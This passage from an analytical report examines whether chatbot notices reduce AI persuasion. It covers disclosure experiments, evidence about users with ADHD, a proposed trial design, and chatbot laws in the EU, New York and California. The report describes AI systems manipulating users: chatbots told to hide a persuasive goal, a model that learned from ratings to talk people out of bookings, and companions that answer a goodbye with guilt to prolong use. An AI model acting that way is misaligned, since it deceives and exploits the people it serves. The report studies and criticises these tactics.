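Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, by 13.1 points with the identity disclosure and by 6.3 points with the intent disclosure. After adjusting for people's starting opinions, the researchers estimated that the identity disclosure changed the chatbot's effect by only 0.06 points. The intent disclosure reduced the chatbot's effect by 6.8 points compared with the identity disclosure (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). The researchers estimated that the intent disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence for all 60 policies.

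The identity disclosure gave people almost no new information. When asked at the end whom they had talked to, 98% of the group without a notice said an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of that group falsely remembered seeing an AI label. Of the people who got the identity disclosure, 97.8% recalled it, so visibility was not the problem. The banner also reminded them throughout the conversation, but this made no difference over a few rounds. Whether reminders help or harm people over months of use is a separate dispute.

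Fewer people, 79.1%, recalled the intent disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who recalled it, about two thirds of the identity disclosure's effect. This calculation assumes that the disclosure had no effect on anyone who did not recall it. Some people may have become more careful and then forgotten the disclosure, which would make the estimate too high.

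People who saw the intent disclosure were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and they found the conversation more manipulative. They also argued back more, with 15.5% using a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They were not significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people without a notice, 3.4 against 3.0 on average. A company that judged the notice by conversation length would not see that its chatbot had become less persuasive.

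These results fit the theory that people resist once they understand that someone is trying to persuade them. They don't prove that understanding caused the resistance, because the researchers measured both only after the conversation, so the premise that disclosure works only through noticing remains unproven. People who saw the intent disclosure also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly and were more willing to see it penalised, which gives organisations a reason to drop a tactic they would have to announce. The experiment could not test whether organisations would drop it, since the campaign was the same for everyone.

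The result may overstate how well the disclosure protected participants. They reported their own opinions minutes after the notice, and people who have just read that a chatbot wants to change their mind may be reluctant to admit that it has. Salvi and colleagues recorded an actual choice, so this problem is less likely to have affected their result.

The other reason is that people can be less persuaded without judging the claims any better. The notice told people to expect one-sided arguments but did not say which claims were wrong. It might have made them reject good evidence along with bad, much as a general warning can make people suspicious of honest designs. Some caution was probably justified, though. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their prompt from an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time with this style of persuasion, compared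 with 78% for other styles.

### Why the results differ

The next table shows each result as the share of the AI's influence that the disclosure removed. A negative number means the influence increased. The ranges come from 95% confidence intervals and are slightly too narrow because they ignore uncertainty in the estimate of the AI's influence without a disclosure.

| Disclosure | Experiment | Influence to be reduced | Share removed | Likely range |
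|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, on a written message | Gallegos and colleagues | 9.7 points of policy support | About 0% | −20% to 18% |
| Identity, in a chat | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6 points of policy support | About 0% | −20% to 19% |
| Sponsorship, with a general warning | Salvi and colleagues | 41.2 points above chance | 14% | −3% to 31% |
| Intent, with the instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 12.6 points of policy support | 54% | 35% to 73% |

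The intent disclosure clearly worked better than the identity disclosure, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assigned people to the two at random and changed nothing else. The sponsorship result was much weaker than the intent result, probably not by chance alone. That gap is harder to explain because the two experiments differed in the disclosure, the task and the way the researchers measured influence.

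A lack of new information explains only two of the four weak results. The identity notice in the chat failed because nearly everyone knew that they were talking to an AI, and the label on a brand's own Facebook post had no effect because it was also redundant. But most of Gallegos and colleagues' participants did not know that an AI had written the message. In the bookshop, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias without a disclosure, so the sponsorship must have been new to many of those who saw the label.

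The information also has to give people a reason to change their minds. Someone who learns that a chatbot was instructed to argue for one side can infer that it may be leaving out the case for the other, but knowing only that an AI wrote an argument doesn't support that inference. The "Sponsored" label gave readers a reason to doubt the praise for one book, but didn't reveal that the chatbot was underselling the rest.

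Specific wording may have helped as well. Salvi and colleagues' warning stated only that the chatbot would promote some products, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card gave the chatbot's exact position and methods. But the card combined too many pieces of information to show which of them mattered. The statement that the chatbot had orders to hide its goal may have had an especially strong effect, because it suggests that someone has something to conceal. A company whose chatbot promotes products openly could truthfully omit that statement, and its notice might then be less effective.

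Resisting was also easier in the political experiment. Participants had stated their opinion a few minutes earlier and could return to it. The bookshop readers had asked for a recommendation and often had no earlier preference among the five books. If they distrusted the chatbot, they had to choose another book it had described, or search again and get more of its descriptions.

Notices can still work in practical tasks. One type of warning made participants in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study less likely to follow a chatbot's suggestions, but the sentence about personal data in Bogliacino and colleagues' experiment had no significant effect.

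A better test would use one bookshop and randomly show people no notice, a "Sponsored" label or a full statement such as "This assistant has instructions to make the sponsored book sound better than the others." If the full statement halved the chatbot's influence there too, the wording would probably explain the difference. If it did little, the shopping task would be the more likely explanation. Also giving some people neutral descriptions would show whether independent information helps them use a warning.

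For now, the fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is too broad. It fits the two tests of identity disclosures and nearly fits the sponsorship test, but it doesn't fit the intent disclosure, which most people recalled and which substantially changed their reported opinions.

### The limits of an intent disclosure

Even the successful disclosure left about half of the effect in place, so anyone who wants to stop a chatbot from influencing people against their interests has reason to ask for more than a notice. But not all of the remaining 6.3 points count as a failure. People heard arguments and facts about policies on which many had no strong views, and some may have changed their minds for good reasons.

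The effect may also fade with repetition, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge. Participants saw the card once, in a paid study that made them wait ten seconds. Someone who opens an app every day would soon stop reading it. Suppose only 30% of users (an invented number) still read the notice after a month, and it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points for each of them. The average reduction would be 2.6 points, about a fifth of the chatbot's effect. A notice that appears only when the chatbot starts to promote something might stay effective longer, but these experiments didn't test that.

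An intent disclosure also depends on an honest operator. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr controlled their chatbot's instructions, so they could quote them. A company might describe the same instructions as "helping you find the right plan", and such a reassuring notice could make users less careful than no notice. The researchers therefore want these disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. An auditor would need to compare the notice with the system prompt.

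The notice is much harder to write when nobody instructed the model to manipulate. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned from user ratings to talk people out of bookings that it could not make, so its developers would have had no instruction to quote. A company could still disclose what it rewards in training, but none of these experiments tested such a statement. That disclosure would be closer to the general warning in the bookshop than to a card that names a position and a method, so it might well have a weaker effect.

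The results are also a poor guide to AI companions. Gallegos and colleagues' participants read a single message, Salvi and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chats lasted at most six rounds. No participant had a relationship with the chatbot or used it for months. The experiments measured opinions and a choice of book, while the main worry about companions is that people will stay longer, spend more or come to depend on them.

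People who use companion apps may have more reason to dismiss an intent disclosure than people talking to a campaign's chatbot, because accepting it would mean thinking differently about a chatbot they consider a friend. Companion users may also be better able to check the disclosure, because they know how the app usually responds when they say goodbye. To find out which matters more, researchers would have to show the disclosure to some companion users and not others, and follow both groups for months.

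## Judging the evidence for users with ADHD

The disclosure experiments recruited the general public, so they offer little evidence about people with ADHD. *Impulsivity is the principal correlate of problematic internet use in young adults* (Giacovelli, Fedeli and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 2.8% of adults have ADHD. At that rate, an experiment with 1,500 adults, like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, would include about 42 people with ADHD, or 14 for each version of the notice.

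Only indirect evidence can therefore support the claim that disclosure will protect users with ADHD least. The closest evidence comes from Mildner and colleagues, who compared people with and without ADHD on a mock social network. They did not test a chatbot or a disclosure, but they measured both recognition and avoidance of dark patterns, which few studies do.

### The mock social network

Mildner and colleagues recruited weekly social media users through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. After exclusions, they had 68 people who said they had ADHD and 67 who did not. Participants opened a working imitation of a social network on their phones and played a fictional person who wanted to get back in touch with family and friends on a new app. The character's phone number, birthday and other details stayed on their computer screens for them to copy.

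Participants had to create an account, choosing between a free one and a paid premium one, and then comment on a post. The site made them fill in a profile before they could comment. Each task had a neutral version and a version with dark patterns, and each participant got one of the four possible combinations. The dark version of the first task highlighted the premium account. In the dark version of the second, a smiley looked sad when the profile was empty and happier as participants entered more data.

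After each task, participants rated six statements from 1 to 7, one for each characteristic of dark patterns that Mathur and colleagues had proposed. For example, they rated how far the effects of some design choices had been hidden from them. They then read a definition of dark patterns and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" when asked if they had noticed anything that fitted it, so the study measured whether participants recognised dark patterns when prompted.

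### Recognition in the two groups

The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly on any of the six statements in either task. Participants rated the dark and neutral versions differently on all six statements in the account task, but about the same in the comment task, despite the smiley. The tasks always came in the same order, so the first may have affected how participants judged the second. The dark patterns in the second task may also have been harder to spot.

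The study found no significant difference in how well the groups recognised dark patterns, which makes a very large difference unlikely, but it could have missed a modest one. With 68 and 67 people, the standard error of the difference between the groups' average ratings is √(1/68 + 1/67), or 0.17 standard deviations. If the averages had been identical, the 95% confidence interval would extend 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −0.34 to 0.34 standard deviations. If the true difference were 0.34, a randomly chosen person from the lower-scoring group would score below a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

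Mildner and colleagues planned for a difference of 0.5 standard deviations. With 64 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of finding a significant result if the true difference is that large. If the true difference is 0.25, the chance is only about 30%. Researchers who want to show that two groups are practically equal need to decide in advance which differences are too small to matter. If they set the limit at 0.2 standard deviations, they would need about 430 people per group, even if the true difference were zero.

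The study is even less precise about how well people told manipulative screens from neutral ones, because the range of ±0.34 applies to how highly each group rated the screens overall. Comparing the groups' ability to tell the screens apart requires testing whether the dark version raised ratings more in one group than in the other. Mildner and colleagues found no significant difference here either, but this comparison divides the sample into four cells of 33 to 35 people, so its interval is about twice as wide, at two thirds of a standard deviation either way.

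The answers about the definition are hard to interpret because the paper's text and table are inconsistent. The text reports no significant effects, but the table reports that participants answered differently after the dark and neutral versions (p < 0.01) and that the difference between people with and without ADHD narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). If the table is right, a definition helped people recognise the dark version, which would slightly support the case for disclosure. The near-significant difference between the groups would be about a third of a standard deviation, but the paper does not report which group answered yes more often.

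### What the two groups did

The table shows four choices that participants made in the two tasks. The percentages for the three boxes come from the published counts.

| Choice | No ADHD, neutral | No ADHD, dark | ADHD, neutral | ADHD, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the free account | 97% | 67% | 91% | 87% |
| Agreed to upload contacts | 41% | 100% | 45% | 97% |
| Agreed to emails from partners | 53% | 97% | 58% | 94% |
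| Agreed to data tracking | 30% | 56% | 30% | 43% |

The most striking result is that the dark version reduced the share of people choosing the free account by 30 percentage points among those without ADHD but by only 4 points among those with it. The difference between these effects was statistically significant, but it depends on few people. Among those who saw the dark version, about 11 of the 33 without ADHD chose the premium account, compared with four or five of the 35 with ADHD. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 26-point difference runs from 3 to 49 points.

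Of the 68 people who saw the dark version, 67 left the contact-upload box ticked. The counts hardly support Mildner and colleagues' report that the dark pattern again affected people with and without ADHD differently. It raised the share who left the box ticked by 59 percentage points among people without ADHD and 52 points among those with it, and the margin of error on that 7-point difference is about 24 points. Most of the difference comes from the neutral version, since both groups were close to 100% in the dark one.

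The personal data that people entered in their profiles support the opposite conclusion. The ADHD group filled in more fields overall, and the researchers concluded that the dark version also affected this group more. They suggest that people with ADHD may need better privacy protection.

This concern is reasonable, but asking people to act as a persona is a poor way to test it. Participants gave away Charlie's data rather than their own, and the information sheet supplied answers for seven of the nine fields. Someone who copied all of them may have been careless about privacy or just following the task carefully. Charlie also wanted to find friends and family, so uploading contacts made sense, and 43% of people agreed to it in the neutral version. The premium account cost participants nothing, so the study could not show whether they would have paid for it themselves.

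The neutral version of the profile page required a first name, a family name and a date of birth, while the dark version also required a gender and a phone number. Participants who entered only the required details would fill in three fields on the neutral page and five on the dark one, but those who copied all seven of Charlie's details would fill in seven on either page. If people with ADHD were more likely to copy everything, the extra requirements would change the two groups' totals by different amounts, even if the smiley had no effect. Mildner and colleagues also excluded 16 rows of data from this analysis as outliers, a sizeable number when there were only about 34 people in each cell.

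Another problem is that the groups also differed in age and country. The ADHD group was nearly three years younger on average. Thirteen of its members lived in Poland, while the paper lists nobody from Poland in the comparison group. The comparison group had 22 people from South Africa, and the ADHD group had 13. Attitudes to subscriptions or to sharing a phone number may vary between countries.

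Prolific did not verify anyone's diagnosis, so some people in the ADHD group may not have had the condition. Such errors usually make groups look more alike than they are, so they weaken the finding of similar recognition more than the difference in account choice.

The study also had about 25 measures, and for each one the researchers could test whether the groups differed and whether the dark version affected them differently. Even if ADHD made no difference to any measure, we would expect two or three of these roughly 50 tests to be significant by chance. The paper reports six significant results. Some are probably real, but it would take another experiment to find out which.

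The results are too fragile to establish that people with ADHD resist premium offers or give away too much data, but they do count against assuming that ADHD makes people more susceptible to every dark pattern. However, the American non-profit Understood (2026) reports in a marketing study for media brands that neurodivergent consumers, who include people with conditions other than ADHD, are about twice as likely as their peers to pay for YouTube Premium or Spotify. Paying to remove advertisements can be a sensible way to avoid distraction, so their higher rate of paying is not evidence that they fall for tricks.

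### Explanations from symptoms and from strengths

Mildner and colleagues offer explanations for both differences. People with ADHD may respond less predictably to highlighted buttons and defaults because their attention varies more, or they may benefit from cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch between ways of thinking. On the profile page, they may have concentrated so hard on pleasing the smiley that they overlooked what they were giving away. People with ADHD often report such intense concentration, known as hyperfocus, although it is not a diagnostic criterion.

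The researchers present these ideas as speculation, and their study measured neither flexibility nor hyperfocus. The opposite results would have been just as easy to explain. Impulsivity would have seemed the obvious reason if people with ADHD had chosen the premium account more often, and loss of interest in a tedious form might have explained why they entered less data, had they done so.

Much research on ADHD has covered only deficits. Mildner and colleagues support a strengths-based approach, in which researchers also study what people with ADHD do well and try to design technology around their interests instead of "fixing" them. They cite research linking ADHD to creativity, flexibility and hyperfocus. This approach is also useful for studying manipulation, because researchers who look only for extra vulnerability could easily miss a result like the one for premium accounts.

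However, the approach does not justify assuming that people with ADHD are protected. Whether a trait helps or harms them depends on what the product rewards. Hyperfocus, for example, can help someone finish a piece of work, but it can also keep them talking to an AI companion late into the night.

Participants' workload ratings also fit poorly with the idea that dark patterns overwhelm people with ADHD. The ADHD group reported less effort, frustration and physical demand than the other group. The dark version increased frustration and mental demand, but not significantly more in one group than in the other. These ratings are self-reports about a task that took a median of 13 minutes, so they can't show how people feel after months of using a demanding app.

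### ADHD and problematic internet use

Many more studies have looked at problematic internet use, which is excessive or compulsive use that causes distress or interferes with daily life. They give some reason to worry about engagement optimisation, but the relationship is weaker and more complicated than people often assume.

Giacovelli and colleagues studied 214 young adults with ADHD at a clinic in Milan, nearly all of whom had completed a structured diagnostic interview. On a standard questionnaire, 62% scored in the range for problematic internet use and another 15% in the highly problematic range. The study had no comparison group, and researchers disagree about where these thresholds should be. The questionnaire also asks about productivity, sleep and daily routine, which ADHD can disrupt on its own.

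Scores were higher among more impulsive patients, with a correlation of 0.345, and somewhat higher among those who had trouble managing their emotions. They were not significantly related to the number of ADHD symptoms clinicians counted. Symptoms may still matter, because everyone in the study had enough for a diagnosis, with an average of 7.5 out of 9 for inattention, and it is hard to detect a correlation when people differ so little.

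Community samples include people with few symptoms. *On the relationship between internet addiction and ADHD symptoms in adults* tested 205 people and found that inattention predicted problematic use. The link was stronger in people who did worse on the Stroop task, in which they name the colour of a printed word while ignoring what the word says. *The association between ADHD symptoms and different dimensions of problematic use of social media* surveyed 3,568 high school students in Norway and also found that ADHD symptoms were linked to problematic social media use, after adjusting for depression and socioeconomic status.

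Reviews are more cautious. *Longitudinal associations between digital media use and ADHD symptoms in children and adolescents* describes earlier reviews that found ADHD to be unusually common among young people with problematic digital media use, but ADHD symptoms to be only weakly related to digital media use in general. *Time Out*, a review of measures other than hours of use, found only two studies linking ADHD symptoms in adolescents to problematic or addictive social media use, and too little evidence for strong conclusions.

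The reason ADHD symptoms are linked to problematic use of social media and games is also uncertain. In *ADHD symptoms and problematic digital media use in emerging adults* (2026), Luka Todorovic and colleagues studied 111 young adults to test whether poor inhibition, sensitivity to rewards or trouble judging time explained the link. According to PsyPost's *Cognitive deficits underlying ADHD do not explain the link with problematic social media use*, these deficits did not explain it. A sample of 111 is small for this kind of analysis, so the deficits may still play some part. But the result is a reason not to treat a plausible explanation based on symptoms as an established cause.

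None of these studies measured what people do after a warning. If impulsivity does contribute to problematic use, it might also make people less likely to act on a notice, although impulse buyers were not significantly more likely to accept the BeanStocks offer. Heavy use also doesn't prove manipulation, since some people spend a lot of time with a product because it helps them.

### Chatbots as help and as company

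People with ADHD can have good reasons to use chatbots. *Navigating Neurodivergence with AI Chatbots* (Giri, Brady and Marathe, 2026) reports interviews with 23 neurodivergent adults, mostly with ADHD or autism. Participants used chatbots to break overwhelming tasks into steps, summarise long texts that strained their working memory, and make emotionally charged messages less upsetting before responding to them. *Two's a Crowd* (2026) covers another possible use through interviews with 14 software developers with ADHD about having another person or an AI present while they work.

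*An Evidence-Based AI Virtual Assistant for Young People With Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* (Bryant, Hallett and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype designed with young people who have ADHD. The researchers designed it partly because access to health care and information about the condition is unequal. A prototype cannot show that the assistant improves anyone's life, but the project shows why keeping people with ADHD away from chatbots would protect them poorly.

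The interviews also revealed risks. Eight of the 23 participants in the study by Giri and colleagues used AI as a substitute for human company, some because they did not want to burden their friends, and some described relationships with chatbot characters. Twelve used it to mask, or hide, autistic or ADHD traits, for example by making an email sound "neurotypical". Someone who depends on a chatbot for company or masking may find it harder to leave than someone who uses it to plan a holiday.

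Interview participants knew about the privacy risks of chatbots but ignored them when distressed. One said, "I kind of just pretend I don't see any privacy issues." This person would have learned nothing new from a notice about data collection. However, the sample included people with several conditions and nobody without one, so the interviews don't show that people with ADHD ignore such risks more often than others. Many people without ADHD would probably do the same when distressed.

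The same difficulty affects *A Conditional Companion* (2026), which describes interviews with 20 people who used language models to support their mental health. Several had more than one diagnosis, such as ADHD with depression and anxiety. All of them already used these tools, so the study left out people who had tried a chatbot and given it up.

Larger surveys have measured dependence on chatbots, but mostly without measuring ADHD. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings on conversational AI engagement* found that people with higher dependence scores also reported more procrastination and more everyday lapses of memory and attention. Both are common in ADHD, though neither is specific to it. Most of these people answered all the questions at the same time, so we can't tell whether they procrastinate because they chat too much or chat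 because they are avoiding work. The synthesis also describes studies in which long-term users of companion chatbots who felt attached to them reported less loneliness and better well-being.

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, points out that addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis. Some researchers have adapted their criteria for it from research on gaming or social media. Those criteria can be misleading when applied to someone with ADHD who opens a chatbot 30 times a day to remember what to do next. Such frequent use might be a warning sign in a game, but here it may only mean that the tool is useful.

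Chatbots can also mislead people about ADHD itself. Qin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When conviction outpaces evidence*, gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao 24 scenarios about adults who wondered whether they had ADHD, to test whether the chatbots could distinguish stronger clinical evidence from a user's growing confidence in a self-diagnosis. The paper's title refers to "diagnostic boundary failures". An identity disclosure would not help a user recognise such a mistake.

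### Warnings, interruptions and lost time

Predictions based on the symptoms of ADHD conflict. A distractible person might overlook a small banner above the chat but be quicker to look at a message that suddenly appears. During hyperfocus, they might dismiss that message without reading it, or the message might be the only thing that breaks their concentration.

Adults with ADHD use calendars, to-do lists and reminder systems about as much as other adults do, but they find them less effective. This is a reason to doubt that simply adding reminders will help. However, their opinions of these tools are weak evidence about notices in a chat, because a calendar alert is meant to get people to start something they may have been putting off, while a chat notice is meant to get them to doubt or stop something they are already doing.

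Another reason for uncertainty is that people with ADHD often have trouble estimating how much time has passed, according to PsyPost. If someone thinks they have been chatting for twenty minutes, the message "You have been talking for two hours" gives them new information, so it could help them more than it would help a user who has been watching the clock. Repeating "You are talking to an AI" would not have this advantage.

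Interruptions may also do harm. A developer who uses an AI to stay on task might lose their train of thought when a full-screen notice appears, and take a long time to get back to work. Researchers could measure this harm by recording whether people finish their task and how long they take. If they measured only how many people stopped chatting, they would count a notice as successful even when it disrupted someone's work.

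All of this is conjecture about notices in chatbots, useful mainly for choosing which designs to test.

### The missing trial

A direct test would recruit people with and without ADHD, have them talk to the same persuasive chatbot, and randomly show half of each group an intent disclosure. This gives four cells:

- people with ADHD who see the disclosure
- people with ADHD who see no disclosure
- people without ADHD who see the disclosure
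- people without ADHD who see no disclosure

Randomly assigning who sees the disclosure lets researchers measure its effect within each group. But they can't randomly assign ADHD, so the groups with and without it may differ in other ways. Researchers would need to match the groups on age, country and education, which the mock social network study did not achieve. They should also record medication and other conditions. Every patient in Milan with a treatment record was on medication or another treatment for ADHD, and three quarters had had another psychiatric condition at some point.

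The required size depends on which claim the trial is meant to test. "Disclosure does not protect people with ADHD" and "disclosure protects people with ADHD less than others" sound similar, but the second takes many more people to test. For the first, researchers can compare people with ADHD who saw the disclosure with people with ADHD who did not:

people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect)²

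The effect is measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false positives in either direction, and the 0.84 comes from a target of 80% power. For an effect of 0.25, about the size of the intent disclosure's effect on policy opinions, the formula gives about 250 people per arm.

To test whether disclosure protects one group less, researchers have to subtract one effect from another. Each effect is itself a difference between two averages, so the result contains the random error of four cells instead of two:

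people per cell = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (difference between the effects)²

| What the trial should detect | Difference in standard deviations | People per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disclosure works for people with ADHD | 0.25 | 250 | 500, all with ADHD |
| It works fully in one group and not at all in the other | 0.25 | 500 | 2,000 |
| It works half as well in one group | 0.125 | 2,000 | 8,000 |

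By comparison, the mock social network study had about 34 people per cell. At that size, researchers can reliably detect a difference between two effects only if it is at least about one standard deviation, which is four times the effect of the intent disclosure. A small study that finds a significant difference is also likely to exaggerate it, because only large estimates reach significance.

The trial would not be especially expensive. Mildner and colleagues paid participants an average of £3.21 each. At that rate, payments would total about £1,600 for the smallest trial in the table, £6,400 for the middle one and £26,000 for the largest, before platform fees and staff costs. Recruiting the 4,000 people with ADHD needed for the largest trial might be a bigger obstacle than the cost of paying them.

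Recruiters could use a screening questionnaire, but not by itself. According to *Two's a Crowd*, a version of the World Health Organization's adult ADHD scale correctly identifies 91.4% of adults with ADHD and 96% of those without it. Of 10,000 adults in the general population, about 280 have ADHD, and the scale would flag 256 of them. It would also flag 389 of the 9,720 who do not, so only about 40% of the people it flags would have the condition.

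If people whom the scale wrongly flags as having ADHD respond to the disclosure as others without ADHD do, the measured difference between the groups shrinks to about 40% of its true size. The trial would then need more than 3,000 people per cell instead of 500. Researchers could avoid most of this problem by recruiting people who report a professional diagnosis and using the scale as a check. Even if 20% of that ADHD group did not have the condition, about 780 people per cell would be enough.

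A yes-or-no measure of ADHD may not be the best one, since symptoms vary continuously across the population. Measuring inattention and impulsivity separately would show whether either predicts how people respond to a notice. The results from Milan suggest that impulsivity deserves particular attention, but a trial would have to test whether it affects responses to a notice and not only hours spent online.

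Researchers would also have to decide whether to compare the groups by how many points of influence a disclosure removes or by what share it removes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot without a disclosure shifts opinions by 12 points in people without ADHD and by 6 points in people with it, and that a disclosure halves both shifts. The disclosure protects people with ADHD less in points, removing 3 rather than 6, but it removes the same share of the influence in both groups.

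For example, if the premium account trick's 4-point effect in the ADHD group held up, even a perfect notice could protect at most 4 in 100 people with ADHD from it. Disclosure would protect this group least, but only because the trick affected them least.

Studies should measure an outcome that participants care about, such as their own money or time. To learn why a disclosure fails, researchers also need to record whether people saw it, whether they connected it with what the chatbot was doing, and what they did next. Better placement or timing might help if people with ADHD miss the disclosure more often, but making it larger would not help if they see and understand it as often as others and still go along with the chatbot.

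A version of the trial for AI companions could measure how long regular users stay after saying goodbye, how much they spend, and whether they still read the notice after several weeks. It should also record whether they got the help they wanted, because someone who stops using a manipulative companion may also lose a source of support.

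## Checking what disclosure and reminder rules ask of chatbots

Companies that offer chatbots in the European Union, New York, California and Hawaii must already give users notices, and laws in nine more American states take effect in 2027. Almost all of these notices are identity disclosures, which did not measurably change an AI's influence in the experiments by Gallegos and colleagues and by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr.

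### What the rules require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied to chatbots since 2 August 2026. The provider, usually the company that puts the chatbot on the market under its own name, must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system by the time they first interact with it. The duty does not apply if this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. Article 50 does not prescribe a particular interface.

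In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but left the transparency duties and their start date unchanged, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act's Article 50 Transparency Guidelines*, a briefing for Irish developers. In July, the European Commission (2026) approved guidelines on these duties. The guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in every EU language, but companies had to comply with the duties in the meantime because they come from the Act itself.

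The Commission said in its press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) that transparency would reduce "the risk of deception and manipulation". Telling users that a chatbot is an AI can directly prevent only the false belief that it is a person.

New York's rules apply only to AI companions. Since 5 November 2025, operators have had to notify users at the start of an interaction, though they need not do so more than once a day, and at least every three hours while it continues. *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), as published by the New York State Senate, requires the notice to state only that the user is not communicating with a human. An earlier bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would have added that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion", but the enacted text omits this.

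*Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), California's first law on companion chatbots, took effect on 1 January 2026. An operator must tell adults that a companion chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and, at least every three hours, remind the minor to take a break and that the chatbot is not human.

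An earlier draft would have required companies to give everyone these reminders and take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 243*. The final law includes neither duty. It also doesn't settle how to apply the reasonable-person test. In *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), the law firm Skadden suggests that companies may want to show adults the notice anyway, because users can sue.

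On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeals SB 243's provisions for minors, but most of the new duties start only on 1 July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). California therefore seems to have no statutory reminder for minors during those six months.

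From July, operators that allow children to use their chatbots must tell them in language suited to children that they are dealing with an AI, repeat this periodically during long interactions, and label advertisements. The full text, which the tracking service GovBuddy reproduces in *SB 1119* (2026), sets no interval for the repeated notice. It also limits children's sessions to one hour unless a parent changes the setting, so most children would never reach a three-hour reminder. An operator that does not determine its users' ages must give everyone the children's protections, so some adults will get the notices too.

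In *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (2026), Tobey, Carr and Atleson found that all twelve laws they compared require an identity disclosure, some once and others repeatedly. Washington also requires providers to prevent their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human. More laws may follow, since state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026).

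| Rule | Who gets the notice | When | What it must convey | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Anyone talking to a chatbot, unless it is obviously AI | By the first interaction | This is an AI | Identity |
| New York, Article 47 | All users of AI companions | At the start, at most once a day, then every three hours | This is not a human | Identity, with reminders |
| California, SB 243 | Users, if a reasonable person would be misled | No time given | This is artificial, not human | Identity |
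| California, SB 243, until the end of 2026 | Known minors | Disclosure, then a reminder every three hours | This is an AI; take a break | Identity, with reminders |
| California, SB 1119, from July 2027 | Children, or everyone if the operator does not determine ages | Periodically in long interactions | This is an AI | Identity, with reminders |
| California, SB 1119, from July 2027 | The same users | With each advertisement | This is an advertisement | Sponsorship |

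None of these is an intent disclosure. SB 243 also makes operators warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors, but that warning does not cover what the chatbot is trying to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point to the EU's regulation on political advertising as a better model, although it does not govern chatbots. The regulation requires advertisers to name the sponsor of a political advertisement and, if they used personal data to target it, to explain the main criteria.

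The American laws also differ in which chatbots they cover. New York's definition, in AGORA's copy of *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, partly by asking unprompted questions about emotions. California's definition requires only that a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so Eichen and Leong expect the law to cover some general-purpose assistants. Both states exempt chatbots that only provide customer service. A bookshop's chatbot that pushes sponsored titles would probably need no notice under either companion law, though ordinary advertising law might require one.

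### A companion that answers "goodbye" with guilt

Suppose an adult in New York opens a companion app at 9 p.m. and sees the line "You are not communicating with a human." At 10:30 the user types, "Goodnight, I have work tomorrow." The companion replies, "Okay. I'll just wait here alone and try not to cry." The user stays another 15 minutes to cheer it up.

The operator has complied with the notification rule. Its only notice appeared an hour and a half before the guilt-inducing reply, and the rule doesn't require another until midnight. If the user had already chatted at lunchtime, the evening conversation could have started without any notice, because one a day is enough.

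Even in a very long conversation, a reminder is unlikely to appear while a farewell tactic is keeping someone there. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective tactic kept people for about 82 seconds. If reminders appear every three hours (10,800 seconds) and someone says goodbye at a random point between two of them, the chance that the next one appears within 82 seconds is 82 ÷ 10,800, or less than 1%.

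In Paris, the provider would have had to disclose that the companion was an AI by the user's first conversation, perhaps a year earlier, unless that was obvious. An adult in California who could see that the companion was software might get no notice either. A 15-year-old there, if the operator knew their age, would currently get an AI disclosure and, at midnight, a reminder to take a break. That reminder at least concerns leaving, but it would come an hour and a half after this user tried to leave at half past ten.

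The sponsorship rule does not apply, because the reply contains no advertisement. So none of the required notices would mention the tactic. The sentence that New York dropped comes closest, since "unable to feel human emotion" contradicts "try not to cry". But users still would not learn from it that the company benefits when they stay.

None of these laws requires an intent disclosure, such as "This companion may act sad when you leave, because we train it to keep you talking."

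New York's legislators addressed this tactic directly with a ban. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the sponsor's memo for a second companion law describes chatbots that simulate sadness and instil guilt to prolong use. That law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), prohibits emotional appeals to minors and to users whose age the operator has not checked, so an adult who has passed an age check could still get the guilt-inducing reply. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and leaves the three-hour reminder in place.

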